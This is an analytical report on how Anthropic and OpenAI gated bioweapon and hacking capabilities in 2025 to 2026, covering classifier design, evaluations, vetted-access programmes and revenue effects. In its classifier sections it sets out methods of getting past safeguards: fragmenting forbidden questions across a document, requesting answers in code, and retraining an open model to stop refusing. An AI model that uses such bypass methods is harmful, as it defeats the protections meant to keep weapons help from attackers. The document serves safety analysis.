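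The strength of the companies' argument depends on what they are asked to give up. A company that paused development could lose its place at the frontier, and less careful competitors would plausibly benefit. A filter on weapons-related biology puts far less business at risk, because most customers never ask about the subject. Fear of losing the market is therefore a reasonable ground for refusing to promise a unilateral pause, but a poor one for removing a filter. OpenAI's clause also covers the filter, and there it has to rest on a different claim, that a safeguard achieves little once attackers can use somebody else's model. That claim is true only if the other model is as useful to them and as easy to obtain.

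Anthropic's 2026 policy follows this distinction more closely. Anthropic promises that, whatever its competitors do, it will maintain or improve its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it used. It introduced these protections in May 2025, when it first applied ASL-3 to a model it was selling, and reports that it did so "at reasonable costs". It credits the original policy with pushing it to develop them. The charge that competition made the promises meaningless is therefore too broad. Anthropic retained the promise it could keep while selling the model, but withdrew the unconditional promise to stop before it had to find out the consequences of keeping it. Anthropic said that no developer had yet been left behind by pausing for safety while others continued, though it thought this likely enough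 to prepare for.

Anthropic weakened other commitments without referring to competitors. By May 2025, it had dropped its promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and promised only to set expectations "with internal stakeholders" that a pause was possible. In the same revision, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a few dishonest employees mattered little to a threat that came mainly from large numbers of users with unguarded access. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that the standard first applied.

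The companies could have made any of these changes without a clause about competitors, because their own boards or executives can amend these voluntary policies. But such a clause can make a company answer publicly for relaxing its commitments. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that others are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the board consults, must explicitly approve the decision. Anthropic must also publish a comparison with competitors and an account of what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make a decision to go ahead easier to criticise, but they do not prevent it.

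All of this applied only to the dangers the policy named. Version 2.2 listed hacking as a capability to study and mentioned tiered access and phased releases as possible responses. Version 3.0 set thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not for hacking. It took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview.

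## 2025 to early 2026: blocking biological weapons help while selling the model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, the first model it sold under its ASL-3 rules. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could not rule this out and wanted practice with the new protections before they became essential.

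Anthropic sold Opus 4 to anyone and withheld only help with the long, multi-step work of making a weapon. At first, its classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic did not aim to block single, easily found facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and completes tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) noted that the launch came amid growing competition to build such agents. ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI rated High for biological risk, a rating for models that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was acting as a precaution.

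OpenAI blocked more than Anthropic did. It trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons, as well as requests for detailed, practical help with modifying or growing viruses and other self-replicating agents, although vaccine researchers also do this work. It planned a trusted-access programme that would let vetted customers get help with modifying or growing these agents, but not with weapons.

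Both companies continued this practice after the first launch. OpenAI gave the reasoning model in GPT-5 the same rating in August 2025. A year later, it was still giving new models that rating, including one it offered to free users.

### The evidence the companies had

Anthropic's most direct evidence was an exercise in which it gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

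| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and thought that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That seems right given how small the groups were. If both averages were off by their full margins in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

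The other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of ASL-3 ability, but 0.72 on a second. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model.

OpenAI made this decision because its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that several increases in capability could together cross the threshold even if each looked minor. Considering the increases together was more careful than the method it had used for GPT-2. Seven outside experts who tested ChatGPT agent without safeguards thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work.

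OpenAI also gave people without a biology background hour-long quizzes about producing anthrax and abrin, a plant poison. They averaged 50.5% on abrin with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. Participants used a version of the product with its safeguards on, so these scores are weak evidence of the model's underlying ability. OpenAI had also designed the trial to detect only a large effect.

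### How a constitutional classifier works

Both companies already trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, but jailbreaks often get past this training. In a test of difficult jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% by itself. Anthropic therefore added separate classifiers, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

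Staff first write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Without the permitted list, the classifier learns to block anything that sounds like chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes many requests and answers in every category. Software translates and rewords these examples and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, while another model invents new attacks. The researchers also add harmless requests written by contractors.

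Anthropic uses all this to train two classifiers, which are also language models. One checks the customer's request. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it and estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set level, the system stops the answer. When a new danger or jailbreak appears, Anthropic can update the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

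The researchers concentrated on *universal jailbreaks*, single techniques that work on nearly every question in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot tell which answers are wrong. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a full answer about each of ten steps, they will get all ten answers only about 0.6% of the time. This example illustrates the reasoning but does not estimate the risk, because real attackers can retry and fill gaps from other sources.

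In a contest with prizes of up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking Anthropic's prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold a model behind it. An improved version refused far less. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind, and on the sixth and seventh days four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

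*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses found in further testing. An attacker could scatter harmless-looking pieces of a forbidden question through a long document and have the model reassemble them. An attacker could also tell the model to answer in code, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. The second generation of classifiers therefore judges each answer together with its request.

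Checking every exchange this way increased the computation the classifiers needed by half, so the researchers added a first stage that needs little computation. This stage is a *probe*, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. The probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it only passes exchanges on and doesn't refuse any itself.

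### What the filter cost

| Version | Resistance to jailbreaks | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | About 44% | High |
| First generation, January 2025 | Success of automated attacks cut from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 percentage points more | 23.7% |
| Second generation, January 2026 | One serious weakness and no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours | 0.05% | About 1% |

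The figures for resistance come from different tests, some with human attackers and some automated, so they are not directly comparable. The extra refusals and computing load are easier to compare. Out of a million ordinary requests, the first generation would have refused about 3,800 extra and the second about 500. A developer with a fixed number of chips could have served about 19% fewer requests with the first generation running on all its traffic, but only about 1% fewer with the second. When chips are scarce, a 19% reduction means a serious loss of sales, while a 1% reduction is hardly noticeable.

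Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of only 0.073% when they ran their own version of the older design, so much of the drop probably came from better tuning rather than from the new design. Anthropic described the extra computing only as "moderate" for the filter used on Opus 4 in May 2025, which came between the two generations.

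Wrongful refusals mostly affect the few customers whose questions come near the forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. When they extended the same method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of all traffic, more than four times the figure in the table. The number of wrongful refusals therefore depends heavily on how much of a subject the developer forbids. It was far higher in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges.

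OpenAI's filter also has two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then decides whether the answer is safe to show. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second stage caught 84% of the dangerous ones, and 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI said it had accepted blocking some safe uses to catch more dangerous ones. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks on early versions, and OpenAI patched all of them.

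Getting past either filter takes time and risks a ban, and some jailbreaking methods also make the model's answers worse. In one test, one method cut Opus 4's score on postgraduate science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could do in a laboratory, whereas the companies' own studies mostly measured what people could write down. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, which Anthropic had just restricted. The models ran without safety classifiers, so filtering cannot explain the results.

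Over eight weeks, participants worked alone and without instruction on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's rate was lower, not higher as the companies had feared, but the difference is not statistically significant.

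The models seemed to help with some of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through nearly every procedure. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

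This is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is also consistent with Anthropic's ratio of 2.53, since a model can greatly improve a written plan without giving its user the skill to carry it out.

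The trial is also limited evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case, because models, specialised tools and people's skill in using them are all changing. For example, a model that stopped making the sequence errors would remove one obstacle that participants faced.

The trial also provides almost no evidence about experts. Novices struggled partly because they could not recognise a bad answer or think of the right follow-up question, and a trained biologist can do both. OpenAI's outside experts had expected people with laboratory experience to benefit most, and OpenAI had designed its safeguards against skilled users as well as novices. However, participants did not have to do some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as setting up a laboratory and obtaining the materials.

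Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their models on evidence that was uncertain in 2025 and looked somewhat weaker after this trial, at least for novices. The restriction was still reasonable because the possible harm was very large and the filter had only small drawbacks. The same evidence would not have justified using the prototype that refused 44% of traffic or keeping Opus 4 off the market.

### The model OpenAI could not filter

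In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss. Because the model was open-weight, OpenAI could not rely on a filter and had to consider how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to do harm.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified an open-weight model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team with millions of dollars' worth of computing but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained it to search the web and solve biology problems, using material prepared by experts. Similar training for hacking had little effect.

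The retrained model did worse than o3, an OpenAI model rated below High, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. It did about as well as o3 on tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests.

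OpenAI had less room for error with gpt-oss than the verdict suggests. It had described its models before ChatGPT agent as already on the cusp of High capability, and it could not withdraw gpt-oss if the estimate proved wrong. Wallace and colleagues admit that better data or tools might have drawn more capability out of the model. OpenAI had also halved some of the biology material in its training data, but this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores, so it could not replace a filter.

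As with GPT-2, each new release also raises the baseline for the next comparison. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend judging the total danger as well as the increase. They expect even small open models may eventually reach High. Developers would then probably need new methods to keep releasing them safely, they say, such as ways to stop users from retraining them for certain tasks.

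## First half of 2026: hacking capabilities sold only to vetted organisations

Filters work fairly well for biological weapons, because few customers have a legitimate reason to ask how to make one. Hacking is harder to filter, because security staff try to break into their own employers' systems to see whether a criminal could, and they write working attacks to prove that a flaw is real. Criminals make the same requests, so a classifier that blocks these requests also turns away the people best placed to make software safer.

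In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both began to consider who the customer was, as well as what they requested, when deciding whether to provide hacking capabilities. OpenAI sold its main models to everyone and relaxed the safeguards for cybersecurity defenders it had verified. Anthropic restricted an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations, and later to about 200.

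### What Mythos Preview could do

To attack a program, an attacker must find a flaw in it and also have an *exploit*, a piece of code or input that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner never intended, such as running the attacker's commands. Anthropic's earlier models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation was one of the main reasons for restricting it. Anthropic's testers were most concerned by the model's ability to build the separate pieces of an attack and join them into a complete one.

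*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how well the model could turn crashes in Firefox 147 into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found the crashes, and Mozilla fixed them in the next version of the browser. In each of 250 trials, Mythos Preview started from one group of these crashes and had to write an exploit that could run code of the attacker's choosing. It succeeded 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

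Nearly all of those 181 successes against Firefox used the same two flaws, according to the model's system card. The test also left out some of the browser's defences, including its sandbox, which confines an attack to one part of the system. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Altogether it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably.

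| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software from a short description | 67% | 83% |
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 trials |
| Full control of a program, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source code | 0 | 10 |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | 16 steps | 22 steps |

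The last row comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute. The simulation runs from first reconnaissance to control of the entire network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

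The simulated network was an easy target, however, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had been given access to the network, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In another outside test, which Anthropic reports in the system card, the model found no new way to escape a properly configured and fully updated sandbox.

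The model also reduced the skill an attacker needs. Carlini and colleagues describe engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training who asked the model one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote about engineers at an AI company, so it is weaker evidence about novices than the biology trial with 153 participants. The costs are easier to interpret. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including the 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic publicised.

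Anthropic judged that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even if it had put Mythos Preview on general sale, though it was quite uncertain. This risk would therefore not have led it to restrict the model.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to organisations whose software much of the world depends on, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. It expected them to search their own code for flaws, examine finished programs without seeing the code, and do *penetration testing* (attacking a system with its owner's permission to see whether the attack works). It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, could apply for access through a separate programme.

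Anthropic monitored what the partners did but did not block it. It used probes like those in its biology safeguards to look for three kinds of activity:

- prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm, which almost never have an innocent purpose
- high-risk dual-use work, such as writing exploits
- ordinary dual-use work, such as looking for flaws

For models on general sale, Anthropic planned to block the prohibited uses and, in most cases, the high-risk work too. Partners could do both because Anthropic had vetted them in advance, so vetting replaced the filters used in a public product. Vetting protects the public only if no one else can use the model, and outsiders reportedly gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview.

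Anthropic reported that the partners found their first 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

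Anthropic has published more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, which shows how much such counts can fall when people check them. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings in that search as high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed that 91% were real flaws, but that only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. The model had done better in an earlier sample of 198 reports, where human reviewers agreed exactly with its severity rating 89% of the time. Even at the 62% rate, the open-source search alone would yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

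On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with existing partners, maintainers, the security industry and the US government. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement does not specify these requirements. The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that Anthropic admitted were not well represented in the first group.

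### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had begun vetting customers two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 5 February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it rated High for hacking. The rating was a precaution, as ChatGPT agent's had been for biology. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate an attack. OpenAI still sold the model, but used classifiers to detect suspicious requests. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a flagged request could go to an older model, GPT-5.2. Anthropic later used a similar fallback for Fable 5.

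In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI offered defenders a way past some of these restrictions. A request to look for flaws looks the same whether it comes from a maintainer or an attacker, so OpenAI tried to verify who was asking. Willison (2026) describes how individuals could upload a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processed. Teams that needed even more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group.

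A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its current model trained to refuse less security work. The more capable GPT-5.5 went on general sale later that month. By 7 May the programme had three levels: GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller group responsible for securing critical infrastructure.

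OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses one example task to compare these levels. A security engineer wants to confirm that a fix works for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and asks for a working exploit, with instructions, to try in a test environment.

At the standard level, either OpenAI's system blocks the request and suggests applying for trusted access, or the model declines to write the exploit and offers something safer, such as a scanner that checks whether a website runs an affected version or instructions for finding signs of an attack in the site's records. A verified defender gets the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable program to run it against, and documentation for both.

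The engineer then asks the model to try the exploit on a live website by running a harmless command there. The middle level refuses and offers to help check systems the engineer owns without attacking them. GPT-5.5-Cyber complies and builds a workflow that examines the target, attempts the exploit and records the result. In OpenAI's demonstration, the model tested this workflow on a vulnerable practice service and took control of the service.

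In this example, the same request produces a refusal or a working attack depending on what OpenAI knows about the account. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, so it did not expect the model to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. It recommended the middle level for most security work. Even at that level, its safeguards blocked stealing passwords, deploying malware, hiding an intrusion and attacking other people's systems.

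### Two ways of choosing customers

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Individuals and teams who pass verification; a smaller group for GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| What the developer checks | How much damage an attack on the organisation's code could do, and its security | Identity, professional purpose and account security |
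| What the developer monitors | Probes look for misuse but do not block it | Classifiers block malicious requests; OpenAI can investigate, restrict or ban an account |
| Who is left out | Most smaller organisations, and almost all individuals | People who cannot prove who they are, and some customers whose use OpenAI cannot see |

Anthropic gave a small group of customers nearly full access, while OpenAI admitted many more and gave them graduated access to its models. Companies outside OpenAI's programme could still buy GPT-5.5 for non-security work and much ordinary security work, an option that companies outside Anthropic's Glasswing programme didn't have with its model. OpenAI therefore gave up much less business than Anthropic, but it needed a filter good enough to stop unvetted users from using the model's hacking capabilities.

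According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, that filter has the same two stages as the company's biology filter. For customers outside the programme, it blocks exploits that chain several flaws together and large-scale automated searches for flaws, as well as malicious requests. Testers from the AI Security Institute spent six hours developing a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but an error in the version it supplied kept the institute from checking whether the changes worked. OpenAI says the version it launched blocked every serious jailbreak its other outside testers had found.

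The companies disagreed about whether existing safeguards were good enough. In April OpenAI thought its safeguards were strong enough for it to sell its current models broadly, and expected similar ones to be enough for the stronger models it was about to release. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. The jailbreak test supports Anthropic's view, since six hours of expert work is not much for a criminal group or a hostile state. OpenAI could answer that an attacker also has to avoid its account monitoring, which can lead to a manual review and a ban. A test that measures only whether a jailbreak works does not show how long an attacker could keep using it.

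Checking customers also has weaknesses. A genuine identity document shows who someone is, but little about what they intend or whether they own the system they want to attack. OpenAI requires users to own the systems their requests concern or have permission to test them, but it acknowledged in May that it needed better ways to confirm this before widening access. Attackers also have reason to steal verified accounts, and from 1 June OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing. In its application form for businesses, *Request Daybreak Access*, which uses the programme's later name, OpenAI accepts that these checks will not prevent all misuse.

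OpenAI also warned that it might limit access for customers who do not let it keep their data, or who reach its models through another company's platform. Some security firms have good reason to want such arrangements because they handle clients' secrets. Others may fail the verification. In *Cyber authentication failure*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that OpenAI's page had not registered their approval by Persona. That is one anecdote, but automated checks on thousands of people will wrongly exclude some of them.

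### The case for a head start

Both programmes depend on giving defenders what Anthropic's Glasswing page calls a "head start". If everyone received Mythos Preview on the same day, attackers could use a flaw as soon as their exploit worked, while defenders were still writing and testing the fix.

Carlini and colleagues expect this disadvantage to be temporary. They compare the new models with *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a routine part of defence. Developers may eventually use language models to remove flaws before they publish their code. The danger is in the years of flawed code already in use, and a restricted release lets defenders start work on that code before attackers do.

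A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts users who have not yet installed it at risk. Turning that information into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Mythos Preview did it without human help for flaws in Linux, and one difficult case took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Anyone who waits a month to install an update would be exposed to such attacks for most of that month, so the head start has to be long enough for developers to write fixes and for users to install them.

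Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a leaked draft, written before Anthropic announced the model, in which the company predicted that coming models would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Mowshowitz argued against general release in *Claude Mythos*. He thought that giving the model to anyone with a credit card would hand attackers previously unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software. He contrasted this with GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back because it did not know what that model might do.

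### Whether defenders could use the time

A head start does little for defenders if they cannot fix the flaws they find. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and found that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596, about 6%. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked it to slow down.

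Anthropic replied that the count was early and probably too low. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Companies that own their code can move faster than volunteers. Customers of Claude Security, a product that used the publicly available Opus 4.7, fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

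These replies are fair, but Anthropic also conceded that the low number reflected a real problem and that it was adding work to an overloaded system. The bottleneck is a reason for a longer head start, or for paying more people to write fixes, rather than for selling the model to everyone at once, since an unfixed flaw is more dangerous when more people can find it. The 90-day period for a flaw that Anthropic reported on 7 April would have ended on 6 July, almost four weeks after the company put a filtered model of the same class on general sale.

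### Who received the head start

Anthropic's launch partners included several of the world's richest technology companies, the largest American bank and three major sellers of security products. These companies could already afford good security teams. Their smaller competitors could not use the model, and neither could hospitals, town councils or most other organisations that run software but don't make it.

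OpenAI presented its own programme as fairer. It wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised to use objective criteria that it could increasingly apply automatically. Yet of the 17 participants OpenAI named in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), eight were banks or investment firms, and most of the rest were established technology and security companies. Five of the 17 were also among Anthropic's eleven launch partners. OpenAI offered smaller teams $10 million in credits, and the programme's lower access levels were open to individuals. But it chose the users of its most permissive model much as Anthropic had chosen its partners.

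Anthropic answers that a fix in widely used software protects everyone who uses it. A small business benefits when Microsoft or Linux's maintainers repair a flaw, even if the business has never heard of Glasswing. If a developer can admit only 50 organisations, choosing those with the most users is a sensible way to protect the most people.

This reasoning doesn't cover software an organisation wrote for itself, or a network it set up badly. The AI Security Institute had found that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems of this kind, so many of the organisations most exposed to it were not on the list. They could still use public models, and Carlini and colleagues advised them to start immediately, because Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere Anthropic had looked. But Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would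 probably need the most advanced tools. Even after the June expansion, Glasswing reached at most about 0.1% of that number.

### Whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger

Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to sell is "a great way to build buzz", but he thought Anthropic's caution was justified. He traced the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw through the system's public records and found that the code around the recent fix was indeed decades old. He also quoted maintainers who had noticed AI's improvement, including Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on Linux and said that AI-written security reports had recently gone from obvious rubbish to real findings.

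However, that change came before Mythos Preview was available, which gave sceptics a better argument than the charge of publicity-seeking. If public models could already find serious flaws, withholding one more model might make little difference. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, weighed this argument in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier AI tools had.

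Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious published vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI still considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models at finding flaws for the same money, because Anthropic had also given partners a large budget of free usage. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them as intensively. Mythos Preview's clearer advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, which save human reviewers time.

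Epoch AI agreed with Anthropic about exploitation. It combined about fifteen hacking tests into one scale and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was about as good and had caused no disaster. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reports that GPT-5.5 finished the British network simulation in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that some comparisons of the two models used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both scored near the maximum. On newer, harder tests, the version Anthropic gave its partners was well ahead. The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence, because OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with filters on its hacking skill and only a few weeks had passed.

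Anthropic therefore had a better reason to withhold exploitation than to withhold the ability to find flaws, which customers could already buy elsewhere. Attackers need a working exploit, while defenders can use one to prove that a flaw is real but can fix most flaws without it. A working filter that blocked exploits and allowed searches for flaws would have given most defenders what they needed, if Anthropic had been able to build one.

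## What holding Mythos back cost Anthropic and what it earned

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from almost all of its customers between 7 April and 9 June 2026. Its revenue more than doubled that quarter, so the restriction clearly did not cripple the company. How much the restriction cost is harder to determine, but the accounts Anthropic published before it sold shares in November allow a rough estimate.

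A short sum gives the cost of a delay:

Net cost = (extra margin per day × days of delay) + customers lost for good − what the restriction earns or saves

*Margin* is revenue minus the cost of providing the service, which for an AI developer is mostly the cost of computing. Only extra margin counts, so if a bank moves $1 million of spending from Claude Opus to Mythos Preview without spending more in total, Anthropic's revenue stays the same. The last term covers fees from approved customers, chips freed for other work, and any losses the company avoids because nobody misuses the model.

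### Sixty-three days of missed sales

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, according to the amended prospectus cited in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue grew by about 47% that quarter, after growing by 144% in the second. These rates imply revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first, which matches the $16.3 billion total for the first half of the year in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026).

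| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | about $1.7 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $974 million profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $567 million loss |

(The first-quarter loss follows from the loss of about $693 million for the half-year in Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion* (2026).)

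All 63 days fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic was taking in about $127 million a day. Any estimate of how much more it would have taken in with Mythos Preview on general sale is a guess, so the percentages below are assumptions chosen to illustrate a small and a large effect.

| | General sale adds 5% to revenue | General sale adds 20% to revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue per day | $6.4 million | $25.5 million |
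| Revenue forgone over 63 days | $0.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Margin forgone, if computing takes half | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
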